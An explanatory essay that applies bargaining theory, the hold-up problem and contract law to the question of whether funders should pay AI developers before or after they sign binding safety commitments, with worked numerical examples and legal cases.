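# Paying AI developers before or after they sign binding safety commitments

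## Why the order of payment and promise matters

Governments and investors supply much of the money, chips, electricity, land and legal permission that companies need to build advanced AI models. Some of these backers want a safety commitment in return, such as a promise to let outside experts test a model before its release or to halt training if a model shows dangerous abilities. A government can provide its support first and ask for the commitment later, or withhold all support until the company has signed.

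The developer is the company that builds the AI models. The funder is whoever holds what the developer wants, whether a government, an investor or a foundation. A concession is anything of value that the funder gives, and a compute grant is free or subsidised access to the chips and data centres on which AI models run. Bargaining theory is the part of economics and political science that studies how parties reach deals and why they sometimes fail to. It explains fairly precisely when an early concession weakens the developer's reason to sign, and by how much.

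### When a developer signs

Suppose a funder can grant a developer computing power worth $500 million to it, and wants a safety commitment that would cost the developer $300 million in delayed releases, extra staff and lost business. If the two sides exchange the grant and the signature at the same time, the developer gains $200 million, so it signs.

Suppose instead that the developer receives the computing power in March and is asked to sign the commitment in June. By June the 500 belongs to the developer whether it signs or not, so it no longer affects the decision. The developer now weighs the 300 cost of signing against what it expects to lose later by refusing, such as a second grant or the goodwill of officials who decide on its permits. This expected loss, together with any penalties, is the developer's future stake. If the future stake is less than 300, a developer that follows its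 financial interest will keep the chips and decline to sign, even if it sincerely intended to sign in March.

For the general case, let G be the value of the grant, c the cost of complying with the commitment, F the future stake, and s the upfront share, meaning the fraction of the grant that the developer receives before it signs. At the moment of decision the developer stands to gain the rest of the grant, (1 − s)G, and to avoid the loss F. It signs if

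(1 − s)G + F ≥ c

which rearranges into a ceiling on the upfront share:

s ≤ 1 − (c − F)/G

With a future stake of 50, the ceiling is 1 − 250/500, or one half. The stake covers 50 of the 300 that compliance costs, so the funder must hold back the other 250. If the stake were 300 or more, the ceiling would reach 1 and the funder could pay at any time. If a commitment costs more than G + F, no order of payment can secure it, and the funder has to offer more or ask for less.

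Paying too much too early can lead to a weaker agreement instead of a refusal. The costliest commitment the funder can still obtain costs the developer (1 − s)G + F, which is 550 when nothing is paid in advance. If the funder has already paid 400 of the 500, the developer will sign only a commitment that costs it 150 or less. Outsiders can easily miss this, because there is still a signed document that both parties can announce.

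The developer makes the same comparison again after signing. If the funder pays the whole 500 at signing, the developer already has the grant and now has an obligation that will cost it 300. It will keep its promise only if it would lose at least 300 by breaking it. If goodwill is worth 50, expected penalties have to make up the other 250. If the developer puts the chance of being caught and punished at one half, the penalty itself has to be 500. Exchanging the full grant for a signature therefore secures the signature, but securing performance also requires a penalty or holding back part of the grant.

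This analysis assumes that the developer maximizes profit, so c has to be read as a net cost. A developer that would have run the tests anyway loses nothing by promising to run them and will sign whether it is paid before or after, though the funder then gains little beyond some protection against the developer changing its mind. The net cost also depends on what competitors and business partners do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it. It includes a case in which a legal minimum for safety raises both companies' returns and makes the product safer. Neither company would have gone that far alone, because neither could count on the other, so rational developers in that position would seek regulation. The paper proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common,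 but in those cases c is negative and the order of payment no longer matters.

### Why computing power differs from cash

The argument so far would apply equally to a grant of money. But a developer can use computing power directly to build better models, and those models change the next negotiation between the two sides.

Payments that help a developer build a stronger model before it signs improve its outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. A developer with a stronger model has more customers, more willing investors and other governments that would like to host it. These payments can also raise the cost of restraint. Pausing training idles a few chips at a small company but a very expensive data centre at a large one, and delaying a release costs more when customers are waiting for the model.

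Let each unit of computing power that arrives early add 0.25 to the cost of compliance. The figure is only an illustration. The cost is then no longer a flat 300 but 300 + 0.25 × 500s, and the developer signs if

500(1 − s) + 50 ≥ 300 + 125s

which gives s ≤ 250/625, or 0.4. In general, if each early unit adds k to the cost, the ceiling for cash shrinks by a factor of 1 + k. A better outside option has the same effect in the formula, because anything that the developer can obtain only by refusing belongs on the right-hand side next to c.

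The table compares the most expensive commitment the funder can obtain with a cash grant and with a compute grant, when each grant is worth 500 and the future stake is 50. For compute, the figure is what the commitment would have cost before any chips arrived.

| Upfront share | Cash grant | Compute grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 550 |
| 0.25 | 425 | 394 |
| 0.4 | 350 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 238 |
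| 0.75 | 175 | 81 |
| 1 | 50 | none |

In the last row, the developer would not sign even a commitment that was once free, because the early compute has added 125 to its cost and the developer has only 50 at stake.

The contrast with cash is one of degree, because a developer can buy chips with money. The contrast can also be reversed, because a funder that owns the data centre and only grants access to it can switch that access off, which nobody can do with money already in the developer's account. Hours of computing that the developer has not yet used still count as part of (1 − s)G. The terms of the grant determine whether the developer receives access or chips, and three years of access leaves the funder with more to withhold than a shipment of chips of equal value.

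### Concessions that bring power

Political scientists met this problem in disputes over territory, where land is both valuable in itself and a source of military strength. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, the challenger announces a new division, and the defender accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and eliminates the loser, and the challenger's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Any concession therefore makes the next demand harder for the defender to resist, and the challenger cannot bind itself not to make one.

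Fearon proved that the defender does not fight at once, provided that a side's chance of victory rises smoothly with the territory it holds. The challenger asks each time for just enough to leave the defender indifferent between fighting now and yielding, and the defender yields. The result is a series of small concessions, the "salami tactics" that the economist Thomas Schelling had described in 1960.

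In the simplest case, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land. Let w be the defender's cost of war and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. The defender then gives up a slice of w(1 − δ)² of the territory each period. If land had no effect on military strength, the challenger could get w(1 − δ) at once and nothing more afterwards. Suppose δ is 0.9 and w is 1, the value of holding all the land for one period. If land had no effect on strength, the defender would give up 10 per cent of it once. Because land does affect strength, the defender gives up only 1 per cent each period, but if it started with half the territory, it has nothing left after fifty periods.

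A party that looks ahead therefore makes smaller concessions when they strengthen the other side, which is consistent with the fall in the safe upfront share from 0.5 to 0.4. How far the concessions go depends on how much strength a state gains from extra resources. If a little more land adds a lot of strength, the state that starts ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the land. If it adds only a little, the concessions shrink to nothing near an even split, because as a state gives up land, its willingness to fight rises faster than its strength falls.

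Peace can break down in the model when strength jumps instead of rising smoothly. For example, one more strip of land, such as the far bank of a river, might give the challenger a sudden military advantage, and the challenger might prefer fighting to living with the present border. A defender that cares enough about the future will then go to war rather than give up even that strip. The challenger would be better off if it could credibly promise to stop there, but it can't. Computing power may well bring similar jumps. A developer that lacks the cluster needed for a leading model gains little strength from the first tenth of that cluster and a good deal from the last tenth.

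Fearon thought the problem also arises outside war, when firms bargain over market shares under the threat of a price war and when parties negotiate an electoral system. It only partly applies to AI funding. A compute grant creates new value, while a border change only moves land from one owner to another, and no funder faces elimination. The largest difference is that Fearon's states have no court to enforce their agreements, whereas a funder and a developer usually do.

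The lack of such a court is central to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so there is always some division that would leave both of them better off than a war. They may miss it because they lack information about each other's strength or resolve, but Powell focused on another reason, the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to a deal that it will later have cause to break. He argued that this problem explains wars over sources of power such as the Golan Heights, preventive wars, and wars that start because striking first is an advantage.

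His condition for a breakdown uses the amount that each side can secure on its own, by force if necessary. Let M₁ and M₂ be these amounts and B the total value that the parties could share if they avoided a fight. The surplus from a deal is B − (M₁ + M₂). Bargaining fails if, from one period to the next, side 1's amount grows by more than that surplus:

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

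To keep the peace, the side that is gaining strength must offer the other at least what the other could get by acting now. Part of that offer is future payments, but once the rising side is stronger, it will not accept less than its new strength can get it. If its strength grows greatly and quickly, the payments it can credibly promise are too small to make up the required offer, and the other side acts while it is still strong.

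For two patient states and a war that destroys a fraction d of everything, the condition for war becomes D(1 − d) > d, where D is the rise in one state's chance of victory. If war destroys a fifth, D must exceed 0.25. The states can therefore still reach a bargain if one's chance of victory will rise from 30 to 50 per cent, but if it will rise to 60 per cent, the rival attacks before that happens.

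This also led Powell to correct Fearon on one point. In Fearon's 1996 model, a jump in strength of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell traced this result to the assumption that war destroys a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the benefits of a very long future. If war instead destroys a constant fraction d of the benefits, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is certain to cause war, which is again 0.25 when a fifth is lost. Small shifts in strength are therefore survivable, but large ones are dangerous when they happen faster than the parties can adjust their terms.

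A compute grant can improve a developer's bargaining position by more than the surplus from working together. Suppose a joint project is worth 1,000, and that without a deal the funder could secure 300 of it and the developer 400. The surplus from working together is 300. If the compute would raise what the developer can secure alone to 800, its position improves by 400, which is more than the surplus. Once it has the chips, it will not accept less than 800, which leaves the funder at most 200. The funder does better to keep the chips and secure its 300. Both sides would have gained from a deal that gave the developer 600 and the funder 400, so both need the developer to be able to bind itself to those terms before it receives the chips.

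Funders are better placed than Powell's states in one respect. A state often can't stop its rival from growing, but a funder decides how much computing power to hand over and when, so the funder and the developer can negotiate the size of the shift in power.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation as two linked problems, first agreeing on terms and then keeping to them. Parties that expect a long relationship lose more by breaking a promise, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. A developer that expects to deal with a government for decades is therefore less likely to cheat on a safety agreement and may take longer to sign it.

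### The hold-up problem

A closely related difficulty in ordinary business is what economists call the hold-up problem. It arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much more within a particular relationship than outside it, before the terms are settled beyond dispute. The other party can then press for a better deal, because the investor has too much to lose by walking away. Investors who foresee this invest too little, or not at all.

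Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the problem with a printing press. The owner installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 to run. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down almost to $3,500, capturing up to $2,000 a day, and the owner still does better to accept than to leave. The owner can also put pressure on the publisher, who has to print a newspaper the next day, by threatening to remove the press, even if removing it would be illegal.

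If a funder builds a data centre to one developer's design before agreeing the safety terms, the developer can then ask for softer terms. The funder must weigh those terms against what the building would fetch from somebody else. A funder that has made an outright gift is in a weaker position still, because it can recover nothing. The developer is also vulnerable if it has planned its next model around chips it has not yet received, because the funder can then raise its demands.

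Safety work can itself be the investment at risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The supplier chooses how much to spend on safety before it bargains with its customers over access fees. Because it bears the whole cost of that spending but receives only part of the gain, it may spend less than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks, but a similar problem could arise when a funder requires a signed commitment before paying. Getting the promise first protects the funder. If the funder also expects the safety work before it has fixed the reward, it moves the hold-up problem onto the developer.

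Klein and colleagues saw two remedies. A single owner can take over both sides of the relationship, or the parties can write a long-term contract. Such a contract is backed either by a guarantee that a court or other outside body will enforce, or by the prospect of losing future business. Both kinds of backing are part of the future stake. The prospect of losing business is cheaper, but it is weak exactly when the developer has grown strong enough to do without the funder.

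### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment is binding when someone other than the developer can enforce it, through a court, a regulator or a contractual penalty. A published safety policy that the company can rewrite at will is not binding, however detailed it is.

The most familiar binding commitment is a contract. If the developer breaks it, the funder can sue for damages or, in some cases, ask a court to order the developer to do what it promised. Damages are poorly suited to safety promises because the funder may struggle to put a figure on its loss when the developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong. The parties can instead agree in the contract on a fixed sum for a breach, but American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

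A condition in a lease is simpler to enforce, because the landlord can end the lease and a developer cannot easily move a data centre. Similarly, the authority that issued a licence can suspend or revoke it. In a settlement with a regulator, the developer accepts duties in exchange for the regulator dropping a case or withdrawing an objection, and a later breach typically brings penalties without reopening the original dispute. A statute binds the developer without its signature. It also binds rivals, which can lower the cost of complying, and it lasts until the legislature changes it.

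A legally enforceable commitment can still be hard to enforce in practice. Klein and colleagues pointed out that parties have to foresee contingencies, detect violations and pay for litigation, and that a party can exploit the delay of a lawsuit even when it would lose in the end. F therefore includes the penalty multiplied by the developer's estimate of the chance that it will ever have to pay. A duty to carry out "adequate" testing adds very little to F if nobody is named to judge adequacy. Requiring the developer to give a named institute access to each new model thirty days before release adds more, because anyone can see whether it happened. The funder must also be willing to enforce the commitment.

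### Forms of payment

Funders can pay in several standard ways, and each leaves a different part of the concession outstanding at a given moment. The eCFR's *§ 34.12 Payment*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, distinguishes two methods for defence department awards to companies. Under reimbursement, the recipient spends its own money first and claims the costs back, usually with an official's approval. Under an advance payment, the recipient gets the money beforehand, based on a forecast of its cash needs. The eCFR's *§ 1108.410 Working capital advance* defines a method that combines the two, with an advance to cover an initial period and reimbursement from then on.

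These methods fix the date of payment relative to the recipient's spending, not relative to a safety commitment. Suppose an agency awards a developer 500 by reimbursement and opens talks on safety six months later. It has paid out little, but it already owes the rest if the developer meets the award's terms, which do not mention safety. The upfront share, for the signing condition, is therefore close to 1. If the agency instead gets the safety terms signed on Monday and advances the full 500 on Tuesday, the upfront share is zero, although the agency can no longer use the payment to influence what the developer does afterwards.

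Milestone payments divide the concession into instalments, and the funder releases each one when the developer shows a defined result. The payments encourage only the work needed to reach that result, so if the milestone is a working data centre, they reward construction and give the developer no reason to look after safety. In an escrow arrangement, a third party, often a bank, holds the money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The developer can see that the money exists and the funder cannot quietly withdraw it, so escrow suits parties that distrust each other.

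A clawback is a right to take back a concession after the developer has received it. Suppose that a developer which refuses to sign expects to lose a fraction r of whatever it has already had. The signing condition becomes

(1 − s)G + rsG + F ≥ c

and the safe upfront share rises from 1 − (c − F)/G to that figure divided by 1 − r. In the running example with cash, a clawback that the developer expects to recover half the money lifts the ceiling from 0.5 to 1, and the funder can pay everything in advance. If the developer expects to lose only a fifth, the ceiling is 0.625. The estimate has to allow for a developer that has spent the money, or gone bankrupt, or believes that the funder will shrink from collecting. Used computing time cannot come back at all, so a clawback on a compute grant has to be a claim for its value in money.

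A funder that wants to be able to reclaim the grant if the developer refuses to sign must also include that right in the original grant terms.

### Why funders cannot add terms later

Under ordinary contract law, a funder that has made an unconditional award can add safety terms later only if the developer agrees, and a developer that already has the money will want something in return. American public funding works in much the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) that a law offering federal money on conditions is "much in the nature of a contract", so the recipient must accept the conditions knowingly and voluntarily.

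That case concerned a statute that paid states to provide services for people with developmental disabilities. One section declared that such people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court read the section as a general statement of policy that imposed no duty, because Congress had used plain words such as "condition" elsewhere in the law when it meant to impose one. Praise for responsible AI development in the preamble of a grant agreement would probably create no duty either.

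*Federal Funding Conditions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that conditions on federal funding must be unambiguous and apply only going forward, so that an applicant can accept or decline them before it takes the money. This rule protects private recipients as well as states, and it covers both the duty and the penalty for breaching it. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Supreme Court added that officials who had not themselves agreed to a funding condition could not be personally liable for damages under it. On that reasoning, a funder that wants a developer's executives to be personally liable for breaching a commitment would need their consent too.

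Even before an award, an agency can set only the conditions that Congress has authorised, because Congress holds the power to spend. A recipient can challenge a condition that goes further. A safety term with no basis in the programme's statute may therefore fail in court, even if the developer signed it.

When a state breaks a condition of federal funding, the government's usual remedy is to end the funding. This sanction is strong early in a grant but has no force after the last payment, so agencies value the right to stop paying, and the US government has moved to widen it. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a plan by the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments to rewrite the general rules for federal awards. The proposed text would let an agency end an award when it judges this to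 be in its own interest, to the extent the law permits, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. The budget office sought an effective date of 1 October 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance* (2026), and would apply the change to new awards and amendments in 2027.

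A right of this kind would let a funder that forgot to ask for safety terms threaten to stop paying unless the developer signs. The funder could not recover what it had already paid, and the developer could still refuse and leave. Another drawback is that a developer that knows the funder may stop for reasons of its own will put less weight on later instalments. If the developer sees a four-in-five chance of receiving them even when it complies, it will value the unpaid part of the grant at only 0.8 of its face value, and the safe upfront share in the original cash example falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

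## When paying first or in stages works better

Most of the good reasons to pay a developer early support paying soon after it signs rather than before. The developer may be unable to comply without the money, or it may doubt that the funder will pay once the work is done. The funder may hope to win goodwill with an advance, or to keep the developer away from a rival funder that asks for nothing in return.

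### Developers that need the money to comply

Some safety duties cost a lot at the start. To protect a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service, a developer may have to rebuild its data centres and vet its staff before the model exists. A young company whose investors will not pay for this cannot comply if the funder reimburses only finished work. It will either refuse to sign or make a promise it can't keep.

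A developer that needs cash before it starts work can still sign first and draw an advance the next day. In the running example, the grant is worth 500, compliance costs 300 and the future stake is 50, so the funder can safely advance up to 250 at signing. A developer that needs 120 to start is well within that limit.

A funder can pay even more of the money early by paying for the safety work directly. Suppose 200 of the 300 goes to building a secure facility and the other 100 to running it. If the funder pays the builder, the developer never holds the 200, and its own cost of complying falls to 100. The future stake covers half of that, so the funder has to hold back only 50. It can spend 450 of the 500 early, with 200 going to the building and 250 to the developer in cash. This works only if the building is of little use for anything except security. If it can also serve as a training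 cluster, paying for it amounts to a compute grant and strengthens the developer's bargaining position in later talks.

Paying before the signature makes sense in one case, when a company has never worked out what strong security would cost. The company cannot sensibly promise that security until it knows the cost, and a small grant for a feasibility study lets it find out. If the study takes 1% of the total funding, the funder gives up almost no leverage.

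### Funders that may change the terms

A developer that complies before being paid is exposed to the hold-up problem, because the funder can demand more once the developer has spent money on compliance. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a recent example of a payer seeking new terms partway through a relationship. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy restricted how the military could use Claude, and in early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

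Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department threatened to end the contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. At the end of February it announced that it would apply the label, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

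The payer in this case wanted fewer safeguards, but a funder that wanted stricter terms could put the same kind of pressure on a developer. Payment in advance would have given Anthropic little protection, because it would have secured at most $200 million, while the designation threatened the company's sales to other businesses that work for the military. An advance protects a developer against non-payment, but a government can also apply pressure through its control of procurement, permits and export licences.

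A developer that doubts the funder will keep its promise wants more of the money up front, but the same doubt lowers the amount that is safe to pay early, as the previous section showed. The funder does better to make its promise more credible. It can fix the terms for a set period, accept a neutral arbitrator and agree to compensate the developer if the funder ends the contract early. These terms also let the funder safely pay more in advance.

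### Advances as a sign of good faith

People often repay trust even when nobody can make them do so. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) tested this with an investment game. Each player in a pair received $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, an anonymous stranger, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player then decided how much to send back. A second player who cared only about money would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

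According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and five sent the full $10. The experimenters then ran the game again with new players who had read a report of how the first group behaved.

| | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average gain or loss for the first player | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
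| Second players whose partner sent more than $1 | 28 | 24 |
| Of these, returned $0 or $1 | 12 | 6 |
| Of these, returned more than their partner had sent | 12 | 13 |
| Average return on $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average return on $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |

First players in the first group therefore roughly broke even, although the experimenters had tripled the money they sent. Those in the second group did better, but the rise in the amounts sent was not statistically significant, and the rise in repayments was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that first players lost money on average in the original study and in many later ones.

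Returns also varied widely around the average. In the first group, as many second players returned almost nothing as returned a profit. A foundation making a hundred small grants might accept those odds, but a government dealing with four or five leading developers cannot, because a single refusal could leave one of the most powerful models not covered by a commitment.

In *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) studied a market that more closely resembles a safety agreement. Buyers announced prices, and any seller could accept one. The seller chose the quality of the goods only after accepting. Buyers offered well above the market-clearing price in the hope of better quality, and on average they got it.

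The same economists ran a follow-up to find out why. In Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, there were more sellers than buyers, each seller could sell at most one unit, and higher quality cost the seller more. Buyers could not specify the quality or punish sellers who delivered poor quality. If everyone had cared only about money, sellers would have delivered the minimum quality, and competition would have driven the price down to the lowest a seller could accept without a loss. Buyers instead offered more than twice that price, and quality rose enough with price to make the higher offers profitable.

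In a second version, the experimenters fixed the quality themselves. The same buyers then pushed prices down towards the sellers' minimum. Much of their earlier generosity was evidently a way to get quality they could not enforce.

It is unclear how far these results apply to companies. Berg and colleagues designed their game to exclude reputation, contracts and punishment, so it measures what people do when they have no future stake. Companies usually have such a stake, so they might repay an advance more reliably than students do. But a developer might have to give up hundreds of millions of dollars that belong to its shareholders, while a student gives up only a few dollars of unexpected money. The executive who accepted the advance may also have left by the time the safety terms arrive. And these games make people look somewhat kinder than they are, because the selfish choice is to give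 nothing and a player who misunderstands the rules can err only by being too generous.

A developer can also repay a favour with a commitment that requires little of it. The first player in the trust game could count the dollars that came back, but a funder may not be able to tell a demanding safety commitment from an impressive document that changes little. The gift-exchange results suggest a more limited use for goodwill, in encouraging conduct that a contract cannot easily require. Generous treatment may make a developer's engineers more likely to mention a worrying result that nobody asked about. The funder can still hold back money to secure what a contract can require, such as giving inspectors access by a certain date.

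### Rival funders that ask for nothing

Suppose a second government offers the developer chips without any safety terms, and the developer can accept only one of the two offers. The first funder's deal is worth 200 to the developer after the cost of compliance, and the developer would also lose goodwill worth 50 by refusing it. The second government therefore has to offer chips worth more than 250 to win.

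Paying the 500 early changes this only if it stops the developer from also taking the second offer. A developer paid without conditions can accept both. An exclusivity clause would prevent that, but the developer would have to sign it before being paid, and the funder could put the safety terms in the same document.

Early access to computing power works better if it makes the developer dependent on the funder's data centre. If moving its software and data elsewhere would cost the developer 150, its future stake rises from 50 to 200, and the safe upfront share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But early compute also strengthens the developer, so it helps the funder only if the developer's dependence grows faster than its strength.

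A more serious difficulty is that a rival with no conditions can deliver next week, while safety terms may take months to negotiate. During negotiations, the funder can provide cash or compute one month at a time, but it can no longer get the original commitment if the total exceeds a ceiling. At 50 a month, a cash grant reaches its ceiling of 250 after five months. A compute grant reaches its ceiling of 200 after four, under the earlier assumption that early chips raise compliance costs.

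### Dividing the exchange into steps

Whether payment comes first or last matters much less if the parties can divide the exchange into stages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling gave the example of two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever gives first risks being the only one to give. If they take turns making small donations, neither risks more than one small donation at a time, and each can see how much future cooperation a breach would end.

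*A Solution to the Hold-Up Problem Involving Gradual Investment* (2004), by Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder, applies a similar idea to a seller whose investments benefit one particular buyer. In their model, no court can make the buyer pay for these investments. If the seller has to invest everything at once, it invests nothing, because the buyer would take the benefit without paying. But if the seller can invest a little at a time, the buyer pays for each piece to get the next. The pieces shrink over time, and total investment approaches the efficient level as the frictions in the model disappear.

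Slower steps, in which the value of the safety work falls less from one piece to the next, make it possible to agree on work that is expensive relative to its benefit. In a simplified version, suppose each piece is worth half as much to the funder as the one before, and the funder pays a fixed fraction of each piece's value. All the remaining work is then worth as much as the piece just delivered, so the funder gains nothing by defaulting and losing that work as long as the fraction is at most one half. If each piece is instead worth nine tenths of the one before, the remaining work is worth nine times the current piece, and the funder will pay up to 90 per cent of each piece's value.

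Most agreements between funders and developers have a fixed length, so it is useful to see how instalments work over a set term. Let compliance cost the developer 60 a year for five years, with a future stake of 50 throughout, and ignore interest. At the start of each year, the developer compares the remaining payments and the future stake with the remaining cost. It stays if

unpaid balance + F ≥ cost still to come

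The funder has 500 to give. One schedule pays 250 at signing and 50 after each year of compliance, and another pays 400 at signing and 20 a year. The "gain from staying" columns show how much better off the developer is completing the agreement than leaving at the start of that year.

| Start of year | Cost still to come | Unpaid after 250 at signing | Gain from staying | Unpaid after 400 at signing | Gain from staying |
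|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 250 | 0 | 100 | −150 |
| 2 | 240 | 200 | 10 | 80 | −110 |
| 3 | 180 | 150 | 20 | 60 | −70 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 30 | 40 | −30 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Under the first schedule, the developer never gains by leaving. At the start it is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so a careful funder would pay slightly less at signing. Under the second, the developer does best to sign, collect the 400 and stop complying at once. It then keeps 350 after losing the future stake, compared with 200 if it had honoured the agreement. Both schedules cost the funder 500 if the developer completes the term, and the developer would sign either one.

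The limit of 250 equals the safe upfront share in the previous section, and a contractual penalty would raise it. If breach carried an expected penalty of 150, the developer would have no reason to leave under the second schedule either.

The first schedule can also fail if costs rise. Suppose the developer grows and compliance costs 80 in each of the last two years. If nobody foresaw this, the developer starts year four with 100 still to collect and a future stake of 50, but it faces costs of 160, so it leaves. If both sides expect the increase, the funder can again keep the developer in throughout by paying 210 at signing and 58 a year. A compute grant may itself help the developer grow, so its instalments should be weighted more towards the end than those of a cash grant.

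Some commitments cannot be divided into stages. A developer can give inspectors access month by month, but it cannot take back part of a model it has published on the internet. More computing power may also make a developer suddenly much stronger. If so, the funder should avoid any single instalment that would leave the developer able to build a leading model alone.

### The last instalment

Staged payment gives the funder a reason to default on the final instalment, because refusing to pay once the developer has completed the fifth year saves it 50. If no court will enforce the payment and the funder does not care about its reputation, it has no reason to pay.

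A developer that expects this will compare the 60 cost of the fifth year with its future stake of 50 and leave at the end of year four. The funder, expecting no fifth year, then has no reason to pay for the fourth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the developer should take the 250 and leave immediately. Pitchford and Snyder's shrinking steps avoid this problem because no step is certain to be the last.

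The developer can cause a similar problem after the final payment. Some duties outlast any reasonable payment schedule, such as keeping a dangerous model secure for as long as copies exist. Once the funder has nothing left to withhold, the developer's only incentives to fulfil these duties are penalties and the hope of future business. Construction clients often hold back a small part of the price until the building has stood for a year or so. A funder can do the same, but it cannot withhold payment for ever, so a licence or a statute is a better place for long-lasting duties.

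If a bank holds the final 50 in escrow from the start, the funder can no longer save money by refusing to pay. The developer then has a reason to complete the fifth year, so the backward reasoning never begins. Escrow does not stop a developer from leaving when the remaining balance is too small, and it would make no difference to the schedule that pays 400 at signing.

The parties also have to agree on who decides whether the developer has met the conditions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss escrow as one tool that could help AI agents (AI systems that act for people or companies) keep agreements with one another. They point out that software can release a payment automatically only if it has reliable digital information about the condition. Whoever releases the payment in a safety agreement between a government and a company also needs reliable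 information about the conditions. A bank can confirm that a testing institute received access on 1 March, but it cannot judge whether a model is safe.

Even specialists struggle to judge whether a model is safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe tests of dangerous abilities as an immature science, in which rewording the questions can significantly change the results. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Making an instalment depend on a model being "safe" therefore invites a dispute. It is easier to verify that a developer has cooperated with testing, for example by giving the institute a month with the model and answering its questions, but a developer could meet those conditions and still release something dangerous.

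If the money returns to the funder after a failure, the funder gains by finding fault with good work. The agreement can instead send the money to a charity or a public research fund. The developer then has the same reason to comply, but the funder doesn't profit from a dispute.

### Several developers at once

A developer may accept a safety commitment only if its competitors do too. Suppose a funder offers each of three developers a grant of 200. Complying costs a developer 300 if it signs alone, because it loses customers to the other two, but only 150 if all three sign. With no future stake, each developer ends up 50 better off if all three sign and 100 worse off if it signs alone. Each might refuse because it expects the others to refuse, even though all three would prefer the joint deal.

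An assurance contract removes this risk. Each party makes a binding pledge that takes effect only if enough others make the same pledge by a deadline. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. If the agreement requires all three developers to sign, each can sign without fear of being bound alone, because its pledge lapses if either of the others doesn't sign.

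A developer that expects the agreement to fail still gains nothing by signing, so it may not sign. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a variant, the dominant assurance contract, that pays those who signed if too few others do. Suppose the funder promises each signatory 10 in that event. A developer that signs then gets 50 if the others sign and 10 if they do not, while one that refuses gets nothing. Signing is therefore a developer's best choice whatever it expects its rivals to do. If all three sign, the funder never pays the 10.

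The grants themselves need to be conditional on the same target. If the funder has already paid each developer its 200, joining the agreement costs a developer 150 and brings it nothing new, even when everyone else signs. The future stake would have to be at least 150 to offset that cost, whereas payment on signing required no future stake.

If the agreement needs all three developers' signatures, any one of them can block it and demand extra money to sign. If two signatures are enough, no single developer has a veto, but each would rather stay outside and pick up the customers that the other two lose.

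The developers also have to agree on what the pledge covers. Many proposals for international AI agreements apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, measured in arithmetic operations. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. They also note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given model, so the threshold has to change over time. An assurance contract with a fixed threshold could become outdated within a few years.

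Such a contract gets developers to sign but does not ensure that they comply afterwards. Chan and colleagues imagine future AI agents that run companies and agree not to build systems above a certain level of ability without safeguards, so long as others do the same. If human-run companies adopted that condition, one breach would release all of them. Penalizing the company that broke its promise would instead keep the rest of the agreement intact. Chan and colleagues also warn that closer cooperation can harm people outside the group. Competition law exists partly for that reason, and it may prevent rival developers from agreeing among themselves to delay their products. The developers would have a stronger case if a government set the terms by law.

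### Regulation and safety subsidies

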